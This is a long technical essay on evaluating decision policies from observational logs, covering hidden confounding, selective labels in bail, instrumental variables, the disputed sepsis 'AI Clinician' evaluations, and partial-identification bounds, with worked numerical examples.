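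An organisation could deploy a small change, collect a new log, and use that log to evaluate the next change. If each round multiplied an action's odds by 1.5, an action that started at 1 in 10,000 would take 23 rounds to become as likely as not. An action with zero propensity would never appear this way, so the organisation would have to try it deliberately. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the log for supported actions and reserves live trials for unsupported ones, which keeps the number of trials low.

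Changing a policy gradually can also miss a plan that works only as a whole. If three unusual moves win together but each loses on its own, making any one of them slightly more common would lower the win rate, so an evaluator who continued only after an improvement would stop at the first step.

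## Hidden confounding in records of human decisions

Staying close to the old policy secures overlap but does nothing about hidden confounding. If doctors choose treatments partly on something they never write down, then patients who received a drug differ from the others in ways that no reweighting of the chart can correct. The condition that rules this out is, for every action a,

Y(a) ⊥ D | X

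Here D is the action that the logging policy took, X is the recorded context, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Among patients with identical charts, knowing which treatment a patient received must not help predict how that patient would have fared under either one. Statisticians also call this condition unconfoundedness, ignorability or selection on observables. Analysts can check a log for overlap, but Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call unconfoundedness "fundamentally untestable".

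### Deleting severity from the chart

If we delete the severity column from the original log of 1,000 hospital patients, importance sampling, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator all return the raw success rates, 0.80 for "always A" and 0.59 for "always B". The true values are 0.65 and 0.725, so an administrator who trusted the estimates would choose the worse treatment.

Splitting the value of "always B" by the treatment that patients really received shows where the error enters:

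V(always B) = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × E[Y(B) | received A]

The last term is the success rate that B would have had among the patients who received A. The no-confounding condition sets it to 0.59, the success rate among the patients who received B. But four-fifths of the patients who received A were mild cases, so the true value of the term is 0.86 and the total is 0.725. The log records no outcomes under B for these patients, so it cannot show whether the term is 0.59 or 0.86.

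In a second, hypothetical hospital, all patients are alike, doctors choose treatments by tossing a fair coin, and treatments A and B succeed 80% and 59% of the time. If severity is not recorded, both hospitals produce every possible log with the same probability, but 0.59 is the correct value of "always B" only at the second. More records would not help, because even with a million patients, the 95% confidence interval for "always B" would extend about 0.14 percentage points either side of 0.59, while the true value at the first hospital is 13.5 points away.

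### Why experts leave confounded logs

Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of teachers who choose each student's curriculum. A teacher notices aspects of personality and aptitude that no test score captures, and these affect both the choice of curriculum and the student's results. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) makes the same point about judges deciding whom to release and borrowers deciding whether to accept a loan.

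Hidden confounding is worse when the decision-makers are skilled, because they act on information that the log doesn't record. A doctor who can tell from a patient's walk that she is too frail for an operation makes better decisions than a doctor who reads only the chart, but the log of those decisions is more misleading. A later section covers this problem in intensive care, where the sickest patients get the most treatment. Recording more of what experts notice reduces the confounding but weakens overlap.

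### Bail and selective labels

When a judge in the United States releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether the defendant committed a crime or missed a hearing, but it can't learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also affects lenders, who see repayment only from people they lent to.

Suppose judges release 70% of defendants with a certain criminal record, and 20% of those released reoffend. A model that learns from these cases predicts 20% for everyone with that record. But if the judges jailed the other 30% because of something they saw in court, perhaps half of that group would have reoffended if released. The reoffending rate would then be 29% if everyone were released.

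The error also matters for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be wrong where accuracy matters most. They also show that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the observed outcomes can be enough to rule out an existing yes-or-no algorithm. This happens when one alternative is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

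In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with judges in courts where cases are assigned almost at random and some judges release more people than others. Their method, *contraction*, starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released and has the algorithm choose additional defendants to jail from that group.

In a made-up example, two judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 reoffend. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 144 reoffend. The algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. Because all 100 were released, the court knows how many reoffended, say 50. Jailing them would have left 800 people free and 130 reoffending, 14 fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate. Hidden confounding can't distort this comparison,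 because the algorithm only changes releases to detentions, and a detained defendant can't reoffend outside.

Using this and other strategies, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that algorithms could outperform judges. In one of their simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate.

Contraction can only evaluate using the algorithm to jail more of the defendants whom a lenient judge released. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released any of the 100 people whom that judge jailed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this gap is typical, because people make these decisions by predicting the same outcome that is missing from the data. Some defendants look so risky that practically no judge releases them, so hidden confounding and missing overlap occur together.

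*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) attributes to De-Arteaga and colleagues a proposal to fill in a bad outcome for cases that many decision-makers consistently refuse. This may be sensible for defendants with long records of violence. But using it to evaluate a policy meant to improve on experts requires assuming that the experts are right whenever they all agree, so a policy that correctly disagreed with them would get no credit.

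### Instruments

The random assignment of judges is an example of an *instrument*, which is something that shifts the decision but affects the outcome in no other way. In the two-judge example, the lenient judge releases 10 percentage points more of the defendants, and 3.6 points more of them reoffend. Dividing one difference by the other gives

(0.180 − 0.144) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.36

So 36% of the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release go on to reoffend. This calculation never uses the defendants' records, so it doesn't matter if the judges saw something the records omit.

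It relies on three other assumptions instead. The two judges must receive comparable cases. Which judge hears a case must affect reoffending only through the release decision. This assumption fails if the strict judge also orders closer supervision of the people she releases. Finally, the lenient judge must release everyone the strict judge would. If the strict judge is softer on drug offences than the lenient judge, this last assumption fails, and the 36% mixes different groups and may not describe any of them.

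Even when all this holds, the 36% applies only to defendants on whom the judges would disagree. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* uses judges' release tendencies in this way to estimate effects for Black and white defendants near the margin of release. These estimates suit a test for bias, which concerns marginal decisions. To evaluate a policy that releases people whom every judge jails, an analyst would have to assume that those people resemble the marginal defendants, and the judges' agreement is a reason to doubt that assumption.

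### Proxies for what the log omits

A log that omits severity may still include variables that correlate with it. Suppose 90% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones arrive by ambulance. The laboratory also runs a blood test on arrival, for research only, and doctors never see the result, which is high for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Neither measurement establishes any one patient's severity, but evaluators can use the two together to correct the estimate.

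| Patients | High blood test | Success rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| Received B, came by ambulance | 74% | 54.5% |
| Received B, came another way | 44% | 77% |
| All 1,000 patients | 50% | ? |

Between the two groups that received B, the share of patients with a high test rises by 30 points and the success rate falls by 22.5 points, so success falls by 0.75 points for each one-point rise in high tests. Half of all patients have a high test, 6 points more than in the second row, where 77% of treatments succeeded. The success rate if everyone received B would therefore be 77 − 0.75 × 6 = 72.5%. The same steps give 65% for treatment A. Both estimates are correct, although the analyst never learned which patients were severe cases. A straight line is enough here because severity has only two levels. A hidden variable with more levels needs more detailed proxies.

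Adjusting for the two proxies like ordinary chart data would remove only some of the confounding, since patients with the same test result and the same means of arrival can still differ in severity. The method requires that, among patients of equal severity, the blood test is unrelated to the choice of treatment, the means of arrival affects recovery only through the treatment, and the two proxies are unrelated to each other.

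If ambulance patients also got faster care that raised their success rate by 5 points on either treatment, these assumptions would fail, and the estimated advantage of B would shrink from 7.5 points to 1.3. No check of the log would reveal the error, because the log does not record severity.

Bennett and Kallus extend the approach to sequences of decisions in which a hidden state influences every action. In general, a policy's value cannot be identified in that situation, and their method needs a suitable pair of proxies at each step. They tested it on a toy problem and on a simulator of sepsis treatment, where the researchers control what is hidden.

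### Logs made by software

A program can act only on its inputs, and engineers can store all of them. If the program also randomises, they can store the exact propensity of each action, which is useful even if some of the inputs later go missing. Suppose software had randomised the hospital's treatments, with the same chances of B as under the doctors, and had recorded the propensity of each decision. An analyst without the severity column could still weight every case correctly, and would get 0.725 for "always B". Bennett and Kallus credit Chandak and colleagues with showing in 2021 that known propensities make evaluation possible under very general confounding. Doctors can't supply these propensities, because nobody knows how likely a doctor was to decide otherwise.

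If a program never randomises, complete records of its decisions remove hidden confounding, but there is no overlap because each context has only one action. If people can override the program, the log also contains human decisions, and hidden confounding can return. For example, the editors who locked breaking stories onto the MSN home page knew something about those stories that was not in the program's inputs.

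Randomising removes hidden confounding only if people follow the assignment. When a hospital randomises a program's advice but lets doctors ignore it, the advice serves as an instrumental variable, and the analyst can estimate the treatment's effect only for patients whose doctors would follow the advice whatever it was.

### Checking against randomised trials

If no test can confirm the condition, researchers can still check how inaccurate estimates that rely on it are. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 using the National Supported Work programme, which gave job training to people with very poor prospects. The programme had randomly assigned applicants to training or to a control group. He kept the trained participants but replaced the control group with people from national surveys, then tried to recover the trial's result with the standard methods of the time.

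The trial showed that training raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886. Many of the estimates based on the surveys were large and negative. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with averages of $14,000 and $19,000 in the two main survey groups. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in finding the models that agreed with the trial.

In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also available, compared them only with similar people from the surveys, and came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for that subset. Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with ten mostly modern methods. After they removed people without close counterparts, the estimates from one survey all centred on the trial's benchmark of $1,911. With the other survey the methods also agreed, but every estimate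 was negative while the trial's was $306. That gap could be due to chance in such small samples. Agreement among methods is therefore weak evidence that their estimates are right.

Imbens and Xu also ran a *placebo test*, which estimates the effect of a treatment on something it could not have changed. The training took place after 1975, so its effect on 1975 earnings must be zero, but every method that used the surveys found a large negative effect. This removes a reason to believe the main estimates, though it doesn't prove them wrong, because they adjust for 1975 earnings and the placebo test can't. A study of Massachusetts lottery players, with six years of earlier earnings, easily passed the same kind of test.

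Average effects were also easier to recover than the differences in effect between people, which a policy needs to choose whom to train. In the full data from the more favourable survey, one method matched the trial's average effect, but its estimates for participants with particular characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data. A policy based on the survey estimates would have refused training to more than a quarter of the participants.

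### Measuring the bias

In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) return to job training with far more data. They linked the records of 105,216 participants to tax records covering 327 million American adults between 1999 and 2025. A machine-learning model uses work history, demographics and neighbourhood to predict what each participant would have earned without the programme. They combine this model with estimated propensities in a doubly robust estimator.

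Unlike most work since LaLonde, theirs does not ask whether hidden confounding is absent. Chetty and colleagues assume that it may be present, since motivation affects both enrolment and earnings and no tax record contains it, and they use 37 randomised trials to measure how much harm it does. In simplified form, each trial provides a difference

observational estimate − trial estimate = bias + sampling error

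The variance of the sampling error is known, and subtracting it from the variance of the 37 differences leaves τ², the variance of the bias. If the bias averages zero, an estimate for a programme without a trial has standard error √(s² + τ²), where s is the usual standard error. With hypothetical values of s = $200 and τ = $500, the standard error is $539. More data could reduce it, but not below $500.

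Their estimates typically had about as much error as the trials themselves, and 60% less than the simpler models in earlier work. This is the best evidence so far that rich records can remove much of the error LaLonde found. It matters because fewer than 1% of roughly 5,000 American job training programmes have had a randomised trial. Chetty also leads an organisation that invests in training programmes using these methods.

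The bias looks worse in other fields. Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024) made a similar correction using 44 trials of programmes in developing countries. After allowing for bias, they found that even an observational study of infinite size could reliably detect only effects larger than 0.3 standard deviations, so it would miss many worthwhile programmes. The size of the bias depends on the field, the records and the method, so an error rate measured on American tax records can't replace one measured in hospitals or courts.

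This result carries over even less well to actions that nobody has tried. Chetty and colleagues observe what participants earned after training, and predict only what they would have earned without it, using data on millions of people who had no training. For an untried action, the outcome to be predicted is the one under the new action, and there are no cases of it to learn from. The 37 trials measure the error from comparing different people, so they don't show how large the error would be when predicting the results of something new. Even the effects of familiar programmes differed substantially between places and years.

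An organisation could build the equivalent record for new strategies by predicting the results of many of them, running trials, and measuring the prediction errors. Using that record to judge another new strategy would assume that the strategy resembles those tested. This assumption is hardest to defend for a strategy that is unusual even among new ones, or that seemed too dangerous to try.

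## A worked case in intensive care

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. The wrong dose of either can do harm, and practice varies widely because nobody knows the best combination. Records of these varied treatments could help identify better policies, but they are hard to learn from because each patient's treatment involves many decisions and the sickest patients get the most treatment.

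### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, introduced a program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. They developed it on records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, in four steps:

1. Split each record into four-hour periods and sort the periods into 750 groups of similar cases, using 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. These groups are the states.
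2. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
3. Count how often each action in each state led to each other state, ignoring transitions seen fewer than five times.
4. Assign +100 to survival and −100 to death within 90 days, and compute the policy with the highest expected total according to these counts.

They evaluated the policy by self-normalised importance sampling with trajectory weights. Every patient whose doctors disagreed with the program even once would have had zero weight, so they evaluated a softened version that follows the recommendation 99% of the time. If the other 24 actions share the remaining 1% equally, a single disagreement still nearly removes a patient from the estimate, because the softened policy is about 2,400 times less likely to take any one of those actions than the recommended one.

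Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the program, chose one by its estimated value, and tested it on data from 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the program and 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the program's treatments had a reliably higher value than the doctors'.

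Converting these values into death rates shows how large the claim was. Rewards lost 1% of their value per step, and patients in the Boston records averaged about 14 steps. At that length, 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in hospital, and the program's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. The claim therefore implies that better doses of two familiar treatments would have prevented nine in ten deaths, although, according to the paper, all attempts to develop new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce sepsis deaths.

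### Critics and the developers' reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 versions in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. They blamed importance sampling, which gives almost no weight to patients whom the program would have treated differently, so a policy could score well just by disagreeing with the doctors about the hardest cases.

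Suppose 900 patients have mild sepsis and 95% of them survive, while 100 have severe sepsis and 50% survive. Overall survival under the doctors' policy is 90.5%. A new policy copies the doctors for mild cases but orders a treatment for severe cases that no doctor has tried. Because the two policies don't overlap on severe cases, those cases all get weight 0, and the self-normalised estimate is 95% even if the new treatment would kill every severe patient.

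Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour periods, because vasopressors work almost immediately. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give the drug, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that period may then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, which could teach a program to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

They also built their own version using data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Its best policy had an estimated value of 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. But for one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

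Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for clinical use. They objected, reasonably, that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a much smaller group, and that a single patient proves little. They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs came only from the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited from this because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This argument doesn't settle the matter, because a policy can recommend more drugs overall and still agree with doctors mainly about low-risk patients.

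The reply also reported that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That is reasonable overlap for a single decision, but if doctors followed each recommendation 5% of the time, they would follow three in a row for only one patient in 8,000. As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues used their transition counts to simulate patients, 22.47% of whom died, compared with 22.5% in the data. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the close match is little evidence of what the program's treatments would do.

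### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined how far such estimates can be trusted. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. The team trained its own policy on data from 19,275 sepsis patients in the same Boston database, again with 25 possible actions every four hours.

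The recommendations depended heavily on how the computer grouped the patients. With 100 groups, rerunning the procedure from different random starting points produced policies that agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Doubling the number of groups reduced agreement with that first policy to 14%.

The main test used 750 groups and 50 random splits of the patients, each with 80% for training and 20% for testing. It compared four estimators: per-decision importance sampling, the doubly robust estimator, and a self-normalised version of each. A policy's true value had to lie between −100 and 100, but the two estimators without self-normalisation gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range.

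The self-normalised estimates were plausible but differed on which policy was best. The doubly robust estimate was higher for the learned policy than for the doctors'. Importance sampling alone showed no clear advantage for the learned policy, and gave its highest estimate to a policy of never treating anyone. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic because its outcome model was. In this study rewards lost 5% of their value per step, so the doctors' policy had a value of about 30, and preventing every death would have raised it to about 50. Gottesman and colleagues note that a model-based estimate of 70 would require both no deaths and much shorter stays.

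The estimates were so unreliable because, on average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in each test set had any weight for the learned policy. Their records averaged 3.7 periods, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 periods for all patients. In a longer stay, clinicians' treatment has more chances to differ from the policy, so the estimate came mostly from unusually short stays. Even if all 25 counted equally, a death rate near the 21% in these data would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

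A policy close to the doctors' own decisions was only a little easier to evaluate. Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state, but only 167 of the 3,855 patients had received the treatment it chose at every step.

### Why "never treat" came out best

The estimate for the never-treat policy gives weight only to patients who received neither treatment during their stay, and most of them were not very ill. Doctors hardly ever leave severely ill patients untreated, so the log contained almost no such cases, and self-normalising the weights made the estimate for all patients depend mostly on the low-risk ones.

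The same gap in the data affected training. Learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Those patients had usually received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Minimal treatment looked better because it had rarely been tried on them, so the data contained almost no bad outcomes from it.

### Plots that flattered random policies

The original AI Clinician paper also offered simpler evidence. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the program's recommendations, and it rose as doses moved further above or below them. A graph of mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses is therefore U-shaped.

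Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for their learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

Most doses are small and a few are very large, so four of the five dose levels lie close to zero on the scale of the graph. If a program recommends 0, 30, 100 or 300 millilitres of fluid at random, a very sick patient who received 2,000 millilitres will have received at least 1,700 more than recommended, while a mildly ill patient who received 50 will have received a dose within 250 of the recommendation. The gap between the recommended and actual doses therefore mostly reflects how much treatment the patient received, and sicker patients receive more and die more often.

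In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, the developers acknowledged another weakness of their plots. They had averaged the gaps over each patient's stay, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as having received exactly the recommended dose.

### Later work on the same problem

Six years after the AI Clinician, researchers still had no standard way to evaluate such policies. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data from the Boston database. The results varied significantly with the evaluation method and the definitions of states, actions and rewards. Under some combinations of evaluation method and reward, random policies scored higher than the learned ones.

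Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, revisited the objection about four-hour periods. They trained policies using periods of one, two, four and eight hours, then evaluated all of them on test data divided into periods of each length. Overall, they found policies trained with one- or two-hour periods the most stable and best performing. The table shows their results for policies trained with two-hour periods, using a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour. The survival rate under the doctors was 94.1%.

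| Periods in the test data | Estimated survival, importance sampling | Effective sample size | Estimated survival, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96.3% | 47 | 96.9% |
| 2 hours | 95.2% | 81 | 95.4% |
| 4 hours | 94.9% | 163 | 95.3% |
| 8 hours | 94.1% | 327 | 96.7% |

Importance sampling estimates a gain over the doctors of 2.2 percentage points where the effective sample size is smallest, and zero where it is largest. Sun and Tang selected a separate policy for each row, so the difference may have several causes. But they saw a similar pattern among candidate policies, with estimated survival close to 100% when the effective sample size was small and falling as it grew. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates don't follow this pattern, and they show a gain of 2.6 points for the eight-hour policy, for which importance sampling shows none.

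Shorter periods and better estimators cannot recover a doctor's unrecorded reasons. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a common example. Doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care. Intensive-care records don't label these decisions, so a program's data show only that the drug was stopped while the patient was still very ill.

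The AI Clinician's developers had anticipated this problem. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were taken off them by the end of the recorded period, and died within the next 24 hours. But this rule removes patients because they died and keeps similar patients who survived, so it could make stopping vasopressors look safer than it is.

### Agreement with the program as evidence

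In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They trained a rule on 3,608 patients and tested it on 10,217 from other datasets. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while doctors did so in 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, those whose treatment resembled the rule's recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital.

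VentPilot, a program that recommends ventilator settings, is supported by similar evidence. Its developers trained it on data from 3,002 patients, tested it on two other groups, and published the results in October 2026. Patients whose care was closer to the program's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients at a hospital in Seoul, and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave the program's policy a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy.

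These comparisons are better than the sepsis plots because they adjust for recorded differences between patients, but they still assume there is no hidden confounding. Azra Bihorac, who works on such methods, points out in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) that doctors may agree with a program more often when a patient is easier to manage.

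### A stroke study whose gain disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested how easily a standard evaluation can make a policy look successful when it isn't. Rhee used records of 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals to learn a policy for choosing among six drug combinations, mainly of drugs that prevent blood clots. The effective sample size for importance sampling was only 0.21% of the log, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation.

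The reward came mainly from a disability score three months after the stroke. When the reward also included a penalty for early deterioration, the learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The gain was small, about 6% of one point on the seven-level disability scale, but the low p-value made it look reliable.

The result also passed a check for hidden confounding based on the *E-value*, which estimates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both treatment and outcome to account for the result. Rhee's approximate version divides the gain by its standard error, so even a tiny gain can have a high E-value if the estimate is precise.

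Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and adjusted the penalty for deterioration in the same way. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

In principle, subtracting such a prediction should not affect the comparison, because both policies start with the same patients and so lose the same amount on average. A gain that disappears after this subtraction is probably an error in the estimate. However, the subtraction was not the only change in the test. The adjusted reward also dropped an extra penalty for death, and the learned policy changed with the reward. Rhee also calculates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit. The results for disability after one year are easier to interpret, because the two versions of the final score differed only in whether Rhee subtracted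 the average score or each patient's predicted score. Subtracting the predicted score instead of the average reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

### Tests on patients

Researchers have tried at least one learned treatment policy on patients. *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (Guangyu Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which a program recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether doctors alone would have done as well. Insulin is also a favourable case for a first test because staff can measure blood glucose several times a day and correct a bad dose quickly, while there is no such rapid feedback for a program meant to improve 90-day survival.

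A randomised trial could test a sepsis policy directly, but the smaller the benefit, the larger the trial would need to be. If the AI Clinician cut deaths from 17% to 2%, a trial with about 60 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a more believable fall, from 17% to 15%, would take about 5,300 patients in each group.

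Such a trial would measure the policy's value without relying on propensities or an outcome model. To test the evaluation method as well, researchers would have to record its estimate before the trial and compare it with the result. A close match would be limited evidence that the method works for other policies, particularly those that depart further from what doctors already do.

Doctors would probably remain free to reject the program's advice, so the trial would measure the combined decisions of doctors and software. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies how such advice affects doctors' decisions. If doctors followed only the recommendations they already agreed with, patients would get nearly the same care as before, and the program's unusual recommendations would remain untested.

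## Bounds on the value of an untested policy

When a log can't determine a policy's value and a trial seems too dangerous, an analyst can calculate the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Economists call this *partial identification*. Sampling error makes these bounds themselves uncertain. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of reweighting methods, treats such a range as the correct answer when overlap is missing, rather than as a sign of a weak method.

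### A drug that nobody in the log received

Return to the original hospital log, with severity recorded and no hidden confounding. A program recommends treatment B for mild patients and a new treatment, C, for severe ones. No patient in the log received C. The program's value is

V = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × r(severe, C) = 0.475 + 0.5 × r(severe, C)

A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so C's value lies between 0.475 and 0.975. The log cannot narrow this interval, as the two-worlds proof showed. To match the doctors' 0.695, C would have to succeed in 44% of severe cases.

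The interval is 0.5 wide because half of the program's decisions lack overlap. If the program chose C for 50 of the 1,000 patients, the interval would be 0.05 wide. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) applies the same idea to treatment effects, combining an ordinary estimate where overlap holds with worst-case bounds elsewhere. These bounds are informative if the group without overlap is small relative to the effect in the rest. For a policy that does something new in nearly every case, the interval covers nearly every possible value.

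The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990 and reviews them in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026). His bounds also allow for hidden confounding, so the 500 patients who received A might all have failed or all have succeeded if given B. Since 295 patients succeeded on B, the value of "always B" is between 0.295 and 0.795. By the same reasoning, the value of "always A" is between 0.4 and 0.9.

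These two intervals will always overlap, because no log can rule out the possibility that the choice of treatment made no difference to anyone. In that case, both policies would have the same value as the doctors' own, 0.695. Without further assumptions, records of past choices therefore cannot prove that one treatment is better for everyone than another.

Some statisticians have doubted that such wide bounds are worth reporting. William Cochran helped propose a worst-case calculation for survey non-response in 1954, but later decided the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Manski replies to such complaints that a wide interval shows how little the data can establish without further assumptions. Stronger assumptions narrow the interval but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

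### Assumptions about the new drug

The table shows how two assumptions about C would change the interval.

| Assumption about C in severe cases | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.975 |
| On average at least as good as A | 0.675 | 0.975 |
| On average at least as good as B | 0.725 | 0.975 |

Even if C is at least as good as A, the program might do worse than the doctors, because they already give most severe patients B. If C is at least as good as B, the program beats the doctors by at least 3 percentage points. But all 3 points could come from giving B to more patients, and "always B" would achieve that without a new drug. To show that C itself adds anything, someone would have to assume that it is strictly better than B, which is what the hospital wanted to find out.

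Another kind of assumption concerns patients instead of drugs. Suppose C had succeeded in 92% of mild cases. If severe patients do no better on C than mild ones, the program's value is at most 0.935. This *monotonicity* assumption reduces the upper bound but leaves the lower bound at 0.475, so it can't show that the program is safe.

Analysts can also combine intervals from different sources. In an example from Manski, the records of three clinicians place a treatment's survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the clinicians' patients would respond equally well on average, the rate must lie in all three intervals, which puts it between 0.5 and 0.6. If the three intervals had no value in common, the assumption would be false.

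### Limits on how fast outcomes can change

If doctors have given a treatment to some kinds of patient, an evaluator can bound its effect on similar kinds who haven't received it. Suppose doctors gave treatment C only to patients with a severity score of 6 or less, and it succeeded in 60% of cases with a score of 6. If each extra point of severity can change the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, the rate at a score of 8 is between 50% and 70%. If the limit is 20 percentage points, the rate is between 20% and 100%.

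Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn this idea into a general method. Their constant L is the most that the average outcome can change per unit of distance between two contexts, and d(x, x′) is that distance. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the bounds on r(xᵢ, a) for an action that had no chance of being logged in context xᵢ are

lower bound = max(0, maxⱼ [r̂(xⱼ, a) − L d(xᵢ, xⱼ)])

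upper bound = min(1, minⱼ [r̂(xⱼ, a) + L d(xᵢ, xⱼ)])

Here j runs over the cases where the logging policy might have taken action a, and r̂ is the outcome model fitted to those cases. To get the lowest value of the whole policy, the evaluator multiplies each lower bound by π(a | xᵢ), adds up the results, divides by the number of cases in the log, and adds an ordinary estimate for the decisions that have overlap. Using the upper bounds instead gives the highest value.

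The evaluator can compute the bounds by comparing pairs of cases, without solving for all the cases at once. Two cases without overlap must also have similar outcomes if they are close together, but this doesn't tighten the bounds, because going from a case with overlap to one without it by way of a third case is never shorter than going directly.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on artificial logs made from a yeast classification dataset with four possible labels. A correct label earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The logging policy never chose a label that had a probability below 5% under the target policy. The table shows how often the interval contained the true value, allowing an error of 0.01.

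| Assumed L | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit | 75% | 96% | 99% |

In small logs, even the intervals without a smoothness assumption often missed the true value, because none of the intervals allowed for sampling error. The collapse at L = 1 and L = 2 occurred because, with more data, the fitted outcomes changed faster than L permitted even where there was overlap, so the method could return no interval. A missing interval is a useful warning that L is too small, but it may not appear until the log is large. With L = 1 and 1,000 cases, the method still returned an interval 79% of the time, and only about half of those intervals contained the true value.

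L = 5 worked well here, but it is a weak assumption. Every measurement in this dataset runs from 0 to 1, and if two cases differ by 0.2 on even one measurement, the outcome of one places no limit on the outcome of the other.

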